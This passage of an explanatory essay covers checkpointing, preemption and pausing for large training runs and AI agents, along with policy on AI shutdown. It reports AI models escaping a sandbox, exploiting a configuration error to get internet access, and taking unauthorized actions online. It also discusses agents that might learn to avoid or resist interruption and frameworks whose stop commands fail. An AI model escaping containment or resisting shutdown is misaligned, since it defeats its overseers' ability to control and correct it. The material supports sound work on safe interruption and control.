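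Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that prediction can work, because they used real interruptions. Their method requests a spot instance and cancels the request before the machine starts, to test at little cost whether the cloud has capacity. They made 336,033 requests across 68 machine types. Less than 1% of the time, the number of accepted requests exceeded the number of machines actually running, so an accepted request is a fairly reliable sign of spare capacity.

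They then simulated a series of database queries on machine types that their model had not seen in training. Whenever the model predicted a shortage, the simulated system delayed the next query. Predicting three minutes ahead reduced lost work by 27%, and predicting 15 minutes ahead by 46%. But false alarms left the machines idle, especially with the longer forecast. If a training job can save in a few seconds, taking an extra checkpoint at each alarm would waste much less time than waiting when the alarm is false.

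### Moving a job between regions

When one region runs out of spot capacity, another often has some. Li and colleagues measured the availability of groups of 16 single-GPU machines in 13 Google zones, counting a group as lost when any one machine was preempted. Among the eight zones they describe, the median lifetime of a group ranged from under an hour to more than 20 hours. Preemptions also came in bursts. In one zone, 85 hours of a 15-day period accounted for 90% of them. The longer an instance had already lasted, the longer it tended to keep running, whereas Daly's model assumes that the risk is constant.

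SkyNomad uses these differences to finish a job cheaply before a deadline. It briefly starts a test machine in each region every two hours, and uses the results to estimate how long a spot instance there would last. It then compares the cost of running in each region with the value of an hour's progress:

value = on-demand price × (work left / time left) / (work done / time elapsed).

Suppose a job needs 30 hours of computing within 45 hours. If it has done 10 hours of work after 15 hours, it is on schedule. An hour of progress is then worth exactly the on-demand price, so any cheaper spot instance may be worth using. If the job has done only six hours of work by that point, the value of an hour of progress doubles, and SkyNomad can use more expensive machines.

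In one real run, an hour of progress was worth about $2.60 when the job lost its machine. A machine in another region cost $1.81 an hour and had an expected lifetime of four hours. Restarting would take six minutes of that time, which lowered the value to about $2.50 an hour. Moving the checkpoint cost $2, or 50 cents an hour over the four hours. The total cost of $2.31 an hour was below the value, so SkyNomad moved the job. If the expected lifetime had been one hour, the cost would have been $3.81 an hour, too high to justify the move.

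If no region is worth using, SkyNomad pauses the job and waits. When the remaining time is barely enough to finish the job, it rents an on-demand machine and keeps it until the job is done.

Li and colleagues tested this on AWS by fine-tuning models with 4 and 14 billion weights, each on one machine with four or eight GPUs. Every job met its deadline. SkyNomad cost 10–55% less than the best single-region method, and 4–44% less than a simpler method that changed regions only after a preemption. The headline claim of savings by a factor of 1.25 to 3.96 excludes the smallest of these savings, since 4% is a factor of only 1.04.

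In simulations based on records of past spot availability, running jobs with SkyNomad cost 11–12% more than with a scheduler that had perfect knowledge of the future, in the main comparison. Much of the saving depends on whether the job can wait. A 100-hour job with no spare time used on-demand machines and cost $4,000 to $5,000, while the same job cost $420 when it had 200 hours to finish.

### Rearranging a job over the machines that remain

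SkyNomad treats the loss of one machine as the loss of the whole group. Earlier systems for training on spot instances tried to keep using the remaining machines. Varuna (2022) divided the model again among the machines still available. Bamboo (2023) had machines repeat some of each other's computation so that they could take over if one was lost. Oobleck (2023) prepared in advance several ways to divide the model and switched between them after a loss. Li and colleagues point out that systems like Varuna and Bamboo use only spot instances, so a long shortage can halt the job indefinitely.

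AutoHet, the system by Wang and colleagues, also handles a changing mix of GPU types. If one GPU is twice as fast as another and both get equal work, the faster one sits idle much of the time. AutoHet therefore groups GPUs into replicas of roughly equal total speed. For a four-layer model, for example, one replica could be a single H800 holding all four layers, and the other could be two slower A100s holding two layers each. The replicas exchange gradients layer by layer because they divide the model differently among their GPUs.

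The calculations within a layer are harder to divide unevenly. Splitting layers differently in different replicas slowed training by 8–49%, because the software had to rearrange the gradients before combining them. AutoHet therefore splits layers the same way in every replica and varies only which layers each GPU holds. It gives slower GPUs fewer layers and places these GPUs early in the model, where they need more memory for intermediate results but less computing power.

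After a preemption, AutoHet makes a new plan and moves the saved layers to match. For example, if three GPUs hold two layers each and one is taken back, the other two take three layers each. The same method lets a job expand when more machines become available. In one test of expansion, AutoHet loaded the state 3.59 times as fast as Varuna's method, which downloaded it from cloud storage.

On mixed GPUs, AutoHet trained up to 1.79 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. But these tests used at most 24 GPUs, and planning time grows quickly with the number of GPUs, from 1.2 seconds for 16 to 159 seconds for a simulated 64. A run with thousands of GPUs would need a faster way to plan, or plans made in advance as in Oobleck.

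### A stop that the program can't refuse

Preemption is a common example of people stopping a program without relying on it to stop itself. Google cuts the power after the shutdown period whether or not the program has saved, so a slow save can't delay the stop. CRIUgpu, by contrast, leaves the program running by default if the save fails.

Preparing a program for preemption can also let an operator stop it deliberately with little lost work. Kempner Institute's *SLURM preemption* describes a training program that saves and exits when the cluster warns of a preemption. An operator can send it a similar signal by hand, and the institute recommends this over the ordinary cancel command, which allows only a short time to exit. A program written for machines that are never reclaimed may ignore the signal and lose everything since its last routine save.

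A preempted job is meant to resume. On the Kempner Institute's cluster, the job can go back in the queue and then continue from the next training step. Google can keep trying to replace a lost machine until capacity returns. SkyNomad looks for another region and, if time is short, pays full price for a machine that the cloud won't take back. Someone who wants to end such a job has to cancel it in the system that restarts it.

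## Stopping a training run on purpose

Developers regularly stop their own training runs, usually to change something and then continue. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training for safety reasons. A run with a recent checkpoint loses very little work in such a pause. Most of the loss comes from idle machines and the time competitors gain.

### Planned stops in past runs

*TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for training through interruptions, reports that training hardware needs frequent maintenance, such as urgent security patches and driver updates. Llama 3's 47 planned stops averaged nearly one a day.

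Earlier runs needed more manual work. Meta trained OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, on 992 GPUs, and its records show more than 40 interruptions in two weeks, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*. Engineers often restarted the run manually. When the error began to grow out of control, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. When the error jumped suddenly during the training of PaLM, another 2022 model, Google's engineers returned to a checkpoint from before the jump and skipped some of the data around it. In these cases the machines were working, and the engineers discarded finished steps because of what those steps had done to the model.

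The pauses of 2026 were longer and had a different purpose. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment). According to *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks from August 18 and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It reports that on September 20, another internal model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. Anthropic also halted some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorized actions on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following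 rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic then put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. The company postponed the start of a run rather than interrupting one, so it had no state to save and no run to restart, though some headlines called this a pause.

### Draining a run or killing it

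A hypothetical run on 100,000 GPUs has steps of 20 seconds and a full save time of 135 seconds, the same save time as on PyTorch's test system. Like Meta's system for that scale, it saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

In a drain, the run finishes its current step and writes a checkpoint before the chips stop, which takes up to about two and a half minutes and loses no work. A hard kill stops the chips in seconds but loses 19 minutes of work on average and about 36 at most, because the newest checkpoint may be incomplete.

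A sudden stop also affects the power supply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists shutting down a whole job among the events that make tens of thousands of GPUs change their power use at once, which Meta describes as a continuing challenge. If each of the 100,000 GPUs draws 700 watts, a hard kill removes 70 megawatts of demand almost immediately. After a drain, the operator can switch the machines off in groups.

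Either method can end a run permanently. An operator who never intends to resume has little reason to save the last 19 minutes of work, unless investigators need the model's latest state. But a hard kill leaves the earlier checkpoints in storage, and an unexpected new one may join them. Beam's separate saving service, for example, can finish writing a checkpoint after the training job has been killed. To end such a run permanently, the operator also has to stop that service and then deal with every saved copy.

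### What a pause costs

The costs below assume a round price of $2 per GPU-hour, so the whole run costs $200,000 an hour. Actual prices vary a lot, and the costs scale with the price. I also assume that a restart takes ten minutes, Meta's upper figure for this scale.

| Length of pause | Save in a drain | Work lost in a hard kill | Restart | Idle machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $7,500 | $63,000 | $33,000 | $200,000 |
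| One day | $7,500 | $63,000 | $33,000 | $4.8 million |
| 30 days | $7,500 | $63,000 | $33,000 | $144 million |

After a drain, idle machines account for 83% of the cost of a one-hour pause and more than 99% of the cost of a day-long pause. Even after a hard kill, they account for more than half the cost of any pause longer than half an hour. The choice between a drain and a hard kill changes the cost of a one-hour pause by about a fifth but hardly affects the cost of a month-long pause.

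The ten minutes may be too optimistic, because a restarted run can take a long time to reach full speed. Slow steps in the Beam run wasted the equivalent of about 34 minutes of training per restart. A similar delay on 100,000 GPUs would add $113,000. Idle machines would still be the largest cost of an hour's pause, but by a much smaller margin.

During a long pause, a company can use its machines to serve customers, test models or train something else, as Reflection did with the Beam cluster. If that work is worth as much as the training, a month's pause costs about $41,000, plus the cost of any slow steps after the restart, compared with $144 million if the machines sit idle. A company can therefore avoid most of the direct cost by planning the pause in advance, unless it has to stop all work on the cluster.

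### Why reinforcement learning is messier to stop

Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text, which the run can load again after a restart. In reinforcement learning, the data comes from the model's own attempts at tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and stopping the run leaves thousands of attempts unfinished.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a run of this kind on about 10,500 GPUs. About 80% of the machines generated attempts, and most of the others updated the model. The attempts ran in sandboxes on more than 20 clusters in two companies' clouds. A checkpoint of the training state was 14.5 terabytes, compared with 7.7 in pretraining. The system saved one every two steps, so a failure in the training part lost at most two steps. But if a machine failed while generating an attempt, the system discarded the partial work and restarted the attempt from the original prompt.

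Completed attempts could also be lost, because they stayed on the machines that had generated them until the training part collected them. Reflection moved some of them early to reduce the loss, but when a fault took down several racks of machines, the run still lost about 7% of the groups of attempts in one batch.

The amount of work lost by killing unfinished attempts depends on how long each attempt takes. Beam's run generated more than 100 million attempts in about four weeks, or about 41 a second. If each attempt took ten minutes, about 25,000 were in progress at any time, and they were half finished on average. Killing them would have wasted five minutes of computing on about 8,400 GPUs, or 700 GPU-hours. If each attempt took ten hours, the loss would have been 42,000 GPU-hours.

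Draining the cluster, which means waiting for the running attempts to finish, may not save anything. If all attempts take ten minutes and began at different times, the drain lasts ten minutes and the average machine is idle for five of them. Killing the attempts would waste the same five minutes per machine. Draining is worse when a few attempts take much longer than the rest, because most of the cluster is idle until those few finish. It makes more sense if other jobs can use the machines as they become free.

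Killing the attempts can also distort the training data. Suppose half of all attempts take 5 minutes and half take 55. At a random moment, 92% of the attempts in progress are long. A system that dropped unfinished attempts would mostly drop long ones, so the model would train less on long tasks. Beam's retries reduce this problem, but if interruptions are frequent, the longest attempts may rarely finish.

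The reason not to wait is stronger in a safety pause, because letting the current attempts finish would give the model more time to act. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped reinforcement learning because models had taken unauthorized actions on real networks. An operator can kill the attempts immediately and drain only the part that updates the model, which loses the half-finished work but keeps a clean checkpoint. Beam's sandboxes also had a network filter that could block connections without shutting anything down.

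### Whether the model learns from being stopped

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked whether interrupting a learning system changes what it learns. They wanted people to be able to interrupt a system repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions.

Suppose a robot earns 6 points for sorting boxes indoors, or 10 for going outside and loading a truck. Half the time when it goes outside, someone takes control and brings it back in, and it earns nothing. Two standard learning methods treat this differently:

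- Sarsa judges an action by what the robot actually did next. Going outside led to 10 points half the time and 0 otherwise, so its value is 5. The robot learns to stay indoors, where people don't interrupt it.
- Q-learning judges an action by the best next action available, whether or not the robot got to take it. Going outside is still worth 10, so the robot keeps going out.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible by their definition, as long as the interruptions leave the robot enough chances to explore. Sarsa isn't, but a small change makes it so. The guarantee covers only what the system learns from being interrupted. A system that could predict that people were about to stop it might still have a reason to resist.

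Pausing a whole training run between steps doesn't raise this problem. The restarted program loads the same weights and reads the next batch, and its training data contains no sign that a month has passed. Interrupting a single attempt in reinforcement learning can raise the problem, because language models usually learn from the scores of their own attempts, so their training is more like Sarsa. If the system scored every interrupted attempt as a failure, the model could learn to avoid whatever usually came before an interruption. Retrying the attempt from the original prompt, as Beam did, avoids this misleading score.

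The order of shutdown can matter for the same reason. In some of Beam's tasks, a second model reviewed attempts that had passed the automatic checks. The system could be set to fail an attempt if it could not reach the reviewer after several tries, so that an unreviewed pass never earned a reward. This is a sensible precaution against cheating, but if these failures count as low scores, shutting down the reviewer first would penalize good work. It would be safer to stop collecting attempts before stopping the reviewer.

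### What proposals for halting AI require

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, defines a "full shutdown" as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, any covered model that the developer controls, and all derivatives that the developer controls. The bill mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly" and to describe in writing the conditions for doing so. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press.

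A hard kill would probably have met this definition, and so would a drain, since a few minutes is prompt by most standards. A checkpoint in storage isn't operating, so the developer could have kept it and still have achieved a full shutdown. The definition also excluded copies that the developer didn't control.

A more recent federal bill, Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model for users, cut off access and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the government could order any of these steps, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its activity records. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Preserving the weights helps investigators find out what went wrong, but it also keeps a restart possible. The bill doesn't explicitly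 require the ability to stop a training run, and it applies only to companies that already offer such a system to others, so a developer with no product on the market could train without being covered.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so nobody could know its length in advance. If each GPU does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run on 100,000 GPUs would pass the bill's threshold in about three days and SB 1047's threshold in about a month. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, the department would also supervise the "destruction" of any superintelligence.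 Saved copies would have to be destroyed too, or someone could load the system again.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, consider what a worldwide halt would need. It would rely mainly on controlling chips. Authorities would track chips, inspect data centers, and either shut chips off or check what they are running. The paper distinguishes limits on training, on running finished models, and on post-training, which is any further training of a finished model. The distinction matters for checkpoints because a run stopped halfway has already produced a model that someone can run or train further.

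They rate controls at the data center level as technically ready. Controls built into the chips aren't ready, and protecting model weights from theft would still take significant effort. They don't discuss checkpoints by name, but any protection for weights would have to cover checkpoints too.

The companies have set their own conditions. According to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), Anthropic will delay its next run further if it hasn't met its safety standards by January, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related projects. OpenAI has proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Either company could drop these voluntary conditions.

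### What a checkpoint can't protect

Technically, a pause is cheap, so a developer can't reasonably argue that it would ruin a run in progress.

The stronger argument against pausing is that competitors keep going. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point about the company's own delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. 第一财经 reports that OpenAI also said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

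A checkpoint preserves the state of a training run, but other developers continue to make progress while the run is paused. After a long enough pause, the developer may not want to resume, because a new run using newer methods and chips would be better than the old one.

How much ground a company loses by pausing depends on who else pauses. If all the leading companies paused for the same six weeks, none would lose ground to the others. If only one country's companies paused, they could still lose ground to foreign rivals. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the superintelligence ban, acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the domestic pause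 would begin without waiting for the result. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, the US could probably pause briefly on its own and stay ahead. An open-ended pause is much harder to defend on competitive grounds, though its supporters would reply that reducing the danger is worth the lost ground.

### Who holds the copies

A checkpoint lets a run pause with little lost work, but it also makes a permanent stop hard to guarantee, because anyone with a copy may be able to restart the run. Even without the training data or optimizer state, they could run the model or fine-tune it.

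The copies are also easy to move. Beam's full pretraining checkpoint of 7.7 terabytes would fit on one large disk, and its 501 billion weights take about 1 terabyte in a 16-bit format. Reflection has published the finished model's weights, so the model would still exist even if Reflection deleted all its own files. Whether deleting an unreleased model would remove every copy depends largely on security. Anthropic said that one of the main reasons for its delay was to protect its model weights better, which is easier to arrange before a run has produced anything worth stealing.

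Deleting all the copies doesn't necessarily end the project either, because a developer that still has its chips, data and code can train again from the beginning. For a run stopped after 30 days on 100,000 GPUs, repeating the lost training would take another 30 days and cost $144 million at the price assumed above. Taking away the chips stops the run only until they are returned. The saved state survives, so training could then resume within minutes. A government that wanted a stop to last would therefore need to control both the chips and the saved copies.

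Inspectors can visit a data center and see whether its machines are running. It is much harder for them to confirm that a company has deleted every copy of its checkpoints. Even if they watch the deletion, they can't be sure that nobody made another copy first.

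## Stopping and resuming an AI agent in mid-task

A stopped training run leaves little behind except its checkpoints, but an AI agent stopped mid-task may leave half-edited files, running programs, and emails that people have already read. Restoring the agent's own state doesn't undo any of these effects, and it sometimes leads the agent to repeat the actions that caused them.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. The model only writes text. As Joshi (2026) explains in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a program called a harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs any tools the model has called, and sends back the results. A tool might run a command, edit a file or pay a bill. A step is one request and the tool runs that follow it, and the harness repeats steps until the task is finished.

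The model's weights don't change while an agent works, so a checkpoint can leave them out. The things that do change are the record of the task (the conversation so far and the work still to do), the files, the running programs, and the world outside.

### Three recovery boundaries

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents and sorted them by recovery boundary, the line between the state that a checkpoint restores and the state that it leaves as it is. They found three kinds:

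| Example | What it saves | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, a framework for building agents | The framework's record of the task, including messages, results so far and pending work | After each round of the workflow | Files and running programs |
| Cline, a coding assistant | All files in the project, linked to a position in the task record | After file edits and terminal commands | Running programs, installed software and files elsewhere |
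| E2B, a cloud service that provides sandboxes | The sandbox's files and memory, including running programs | When the developer's code requests it | Everything outside the sandbox |

In LangGraph, a developer lays out the task as a graph of operations, such as calling the model or running a tool. The framework runs the operations that are due, saves a checkpoint, and moves on to the next ones. After a restore, it reruns every operation that came after the checkpoint.

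Cline saves copies of a project's files in a hidden version history, separate from the project's own. The user can go back to an earlier version of the files, the task record, or both.

E2B pauses the sandbox briefly to copy it, then lets it continue. Restoring creates a new sandbox from the copy. If the harness runs on another machine, the copy doesn't include the harness's record of the task.

None of the three deletes old checkpoints by default, so a stopped task can usually be restarted.

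A tool can also save an agent's progress less often. Inspect, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed for testing AI models, can save a checkpoint every few turns and resume a crashed test from the latest one.

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of boundary matters. They crashed 50 command-line tasks that an agent had already solved, each at a random point, and tried three ways to recover. In one version of the test, the agent received the model's recorded replies, and in the other, a live model took over after the crash.

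| Method of recovery | Solved with recorded replies | Solved with a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Restore the conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Start the task again | 100% | 100% |

When only the conversation was restored, a live model did better than the recorded replies, probably because it could detect that something was missing and repair it. When the files were restored as well, it did worse. The researchers suggest that its repairs sometimes disturbed the task further, but the gap is only seven tasks out of 50, so some of it may be chance.

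Restarting the task from the beginning always worked, but it made the typical task take 1.55 to 1.81 times as long. It would also resend any emails and repeat any payments from the first attempt.

How much of an agent's state to save depends on the task. In a larger test on software bugs, restoring the conversation and files was enough every time, because the result was a set of edited files. On command-line tasks, the same method succeeded only 28% of the time with one agent and 42% with another, because many of those tasks relied on a program that was still running.

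### Making sandbox snapshots cheap

Saving the whole sandbox avoids these gaps, but it used to be too slow to do at every step. Half of the agent steps the Crab researchers recorded took less than 3.34 seconds, and an E2B snapshot takes about one second. The delay grows when many agents share a machine. With 96 sandboxes on one server, a full save after every step made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long.

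Crab reduces the overhead of checkpointing by saving only when something has changed. The harness can't reliably detect changes from the tool calls, because 60% of those in the records were shell commands, which might change anything or nothing. Crab therefore monitors the operating system to see which files and processes are different after each step. It ignores temporary changes, such as a short-lived process that has already ended.

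Depending on the agent, 70% to 87% of steps needed no save. Most of the others needed only a quick snapshot of the files. If a running program had changed, Crab saved it with CRIU, the process-saving tool described earlier.

Crab saves the agent's state while the agent waits for the model's next reply. It holds the reply back until the save is complete, so the agent never starts a step before the previous one is saved. The median save took 0.1 seconds, and 99% took no more than about a second. In a test where agents lost their machines with 60 seconds' notice, saving and restoring together took a median of 0.71 seconds.

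In tests with one crash per task, every recovery was correct, and tasks took at most 1.9% longer than without a crash. The tests replayed recorded replies, so they don't show how a live model would behave after a restore.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, made saving checkpoints faster by copying only what had changed since the previous one. In their tests on software bugs, a step changed an average of 12.2% of the agent's process memory and about 0.005% of its files.

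DeltaBox stores file changes in layers. To save, it freezes the current layer and puts an empty one on top, and to restore, it switches back to the older stack of layers. To preserve the agent's memory, it makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The duplicate shares memory with the original, and the system copies a page only when one of them changes it. To restore the memory, DeltaBox creates a new working process from the frozen one.

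The researchers compared average times on the same tasks:

| System | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox also saves while the agent is waiting for the model to respond, so saving doesn't delay the agent. Its speed matters most for agents that try many solutions and often go back to an earlier point. For these agents, saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time on the other systems and 1–2% on DeltaBox.

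The 10.83 milliseconds don't include writing a copy to disk, which DeltaBox does in the background. The frozen process is lost if the machine fails, and DeltaBox may also discard it to free memory. Restoring from the disk copy took 9.29 milliseconds, which is slower than restoring from the frozen process but still far faster than the alternatives. Agents that had several threads or child processes running when they were saved always have to be restored from disk.

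*Planarian* (2026) describes another such system, which combines CRIU with file snapshots. Fast snapshots make it practical to save after every step, but they cover only the sandbox. Dong and colleagues note that undoing a change to a remote database, for example, would require the service that runs it to cooperate.

### Why a faithful restore can still be wrong

Even a checkpoint restored exactly as saved can mislead the agent, because the restored state may not be consistent with everything around it. *Safe to Resume?* identifies five ways this happens. The examples here are simplified.

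1. **The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs.** An agent corrects a guest list and notes that the list is ready. The checkpoint contains the note but not the file. After a crash, the original list comes back, and the agent sends invitations to the wrong addresses.
2. **The saved parts come from different moments.** A user restores yesterday's budget but keeps today's conversation, in which the agent fixed the totals and confirmed them. The agent submits the old budget without checking it again.
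3. **The outside world has changed.** An agent saves a list of employees who should receive a confidential report. One of them leaves the company. The agent returns to the old checkpoint and sends that person the next report.
4. **The agent does something different the second time.** An agent checks 20 of 500 invoices at random and finds an error, but crashes before recording it. After the restore, it picks another 20, finds nothing wrong and approves them all.
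5. **The checkpoint has no record of something the agent did outside.** An agent books a flight and crashes before noting the booking. It then books a second flight, or changes its plans and leaves a booking that nobody knows to cancel.

The second failure breaks the rule for a consistent state, because the conversation depends on a correction that the restored file doesn't contain. The fifth failure is the output commit problem, described earlier in the cash machine example.

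The third can arise from a single word, such as "today". The researchers counted 1,357 references in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on the circumstances, including 222 uses of "now". If an agent writes a note on Monday to finish something "today" and resumes on Tuesday, it may not realize that the deadline was Monday. A date in the note would prevent this.

### How often the five failures occur

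The researchers ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, or 1,735 runs in all. The tasks covered command-line work, databases and a simulated household. After each run, they restored one checkpoint at random and repeated the work that followed it. The table shows the share of runs with each failure, calculated from their counts:

| System | State left out | Parts from different moments | Outside world changed | Different second time | Unrecorded outside action |
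|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

CrewAI and LangGraph save the framework's record. Hermes and Cline save project files, and Hermes's rollback also removes the latest turn of the conversation. Rolling back with either one often leaves the files and the conversation at different points, so both did badly in the second column. E2B had no failures in the first two columns because it saves files and memory together, but even restoring a complete copy of the sandbox couldn't make the agent act the same way twice.

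These percentages measure how often a restore created a risk, and many of the affected tasks may still have ended well. The researchers counted a different result on the second attempt as a failure if it could have changed the task's outcome, so a different but equally good solution could count. The comparison between systems also depends on when each one saved. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers had it save after every tool call.

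The last column probably understates the danger for agents that handle purchases or email, because few of the test tasks did anything lasting outside the sandbox. The researchers therefore built 96 further workflows that each made a payment, sent a message or changed an online resource. They caused a failure between the action and the record of it, testing both with the action first and with the record first. Recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 cases when the agent acted first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when it recorded first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened.

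The rates are so high because every failure came at the worst possible moment. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but they show that changing the order can't solve the problem.

### Why checks for duplicates fail

Many payment services guard against repeated requests. The sender attaches a unique number to each request, and if the same number arrives twice, the service doesn't pay again. This works for an ordinary program that stores the number and resends it after a crash.

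An agent may have the model write the number that identifies a payment request. If the agent is then restored to a point before the request, the model writes the request again with a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Setting the model to choose its most likely words doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences on the GPU can still change what it writes.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate numbers. The agent made the transfer twice in all 10 runs that returned to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and in none of the 10 runs without a restore.

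The test was small and used a single model, so the 100% rate may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that the restore caused the duplicates. Similar problems also occur outside the laboratory. The researchers found reports of unwanted or repeated tool effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including emails sent twice and customers charged twice.

The simplest fix is for the harness to create the number and save it with the complete request before sending anything, so that it can send exactly the same request after a crash. This prevents duplicates only if the service checks the number, and many services don't. An ordinary email system, for instance, will usually deliver the same message twice.

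### A pause and a crash may resume differently

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five agent frameworks with small programs that counted how many times each action ran. No two frameworks behaved alike:

- LangGraph didn't repeat recorded work after a planned interruption, but it did after the operating system killed the process.
- CrewAI repeated completed work after a restore, although its documentation said it wouldn't.
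- LlamaIndex Workflows repeated the part of a step that came before a pause, as its documentation warned.
- Pydantic-graph couldn't resume at all after a crash in the middle of an operation.
- AutoGen AgentChat was the only one that clearly rejected saved state that someone had altered.

In LangGraph, a task that resumes correctly after a pause may repeat a payment after a hard kill. Developers need to test both cases on the version they use, because Khan also found that behavior had changed between releases.

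Another problem was that when several processes tried to resume the same paused task at once, one human approval usually let all of them carry out the action. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in shared storage before doing anything else. The system accepted the first claim and refused the others.

### Remedies and their limits

**Recording outside actions.** Joshi recommends that the harness log each action with lasting effects before running it and record the result afterward. If the log shows a payment with no result, the payment may have failed, succeeded, or never been sent, so the agent should ask the bank before trying again. This works only if the service offers a way to check. The harness should also tell the model which actions finished and which didn't, or the model may plan its next step around something that never happened.

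If the agent repeats a request that already succeeded, the harness can return the old result without contacting the service. Crab does something similar with the model's replies. Suppose an agent has added the letter "b" to a file containing "a", and a restore brings back the finished file but an older copy of the agent. Crab gives the agent the model's earlier replies, without running the commands, until it catches up. The file then still reads "ab", whereas running the command a second time would have made it "abb".

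This is a form of message logging. If the harness runs outside the sandbox and the sandbox crashes during a command, Crab restores the sandbox and runs the command again. That is fine for a command that only edits local files, but a command that had already sent a payment might send another.

Sometimes an agent is restored so that it can do something different, and repeating the old answers would be useless. Zheng and colleagues propose a system that would handle both repeated work and new work. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log, ignoring details such as request numbers and looking at what the agent was trying to do. If the request matched an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded answer. If it differed, for example because the recipient had changed, the system would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task.

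This system had not been built when the proposal was published, so its accuracy is unknown. Telling a repeated action from a new one could be difficult. An agent might have good reason to pay the same supplier $500 twice, and a system that mistook the second payment for a repeat would leave a bill unpaid. Declaring a new branch doesn't cancel the first payment, so someone may still have to ask for the money back.

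**Checking approvals again.** A restored agent may hold an approval that it has already used. In a second test by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every repeat. Each approval should also specify the exact action, so that approval to delete one customer's records can't be used to delete another's.

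Other facts need checking too, such as whether an employee still works at the company. *Safe to Resume?* found no general way to check such facts in any of the systems it reviewed. An agent that runs for months can have many things to check. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) includes permissions, passwords and unfinished commitments in such an agent's lasting state. It reviewed 435 works and found much more research on storing and retrieving this state than on repairing or withdrawing it.

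A person may also pause an agent to change its instructions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew part of a request midway. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions. An operator who resumes an agent with new instructions should therefore say which earlier work no longer applies.

DeltaBox saves only between actions, when the agent has no half-written files. This avoids many inconsistent checkpoints and leaves fewer cases where it is unclear whether an action finished. But background programs may still be running during a save, and a single action can take hours, so a save may have to wait that long.

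### Whether a stop really stops the agent

Under Joshi's rule, no new tool or model request may begin after a stop. Actions already under way are harder to control. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks and found that none could guarantee that a paused, canceled or timed-out agent would have no further effect. In all five frameworks that supported approval requests before an action, waiting for approval paused only one part of the task, and another action running in parallel could still go through.

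This happened in 215 of 1,200 test runs with live models. It did not show up in more realistic customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time, so a developer could easily miss it in ordinary testing.

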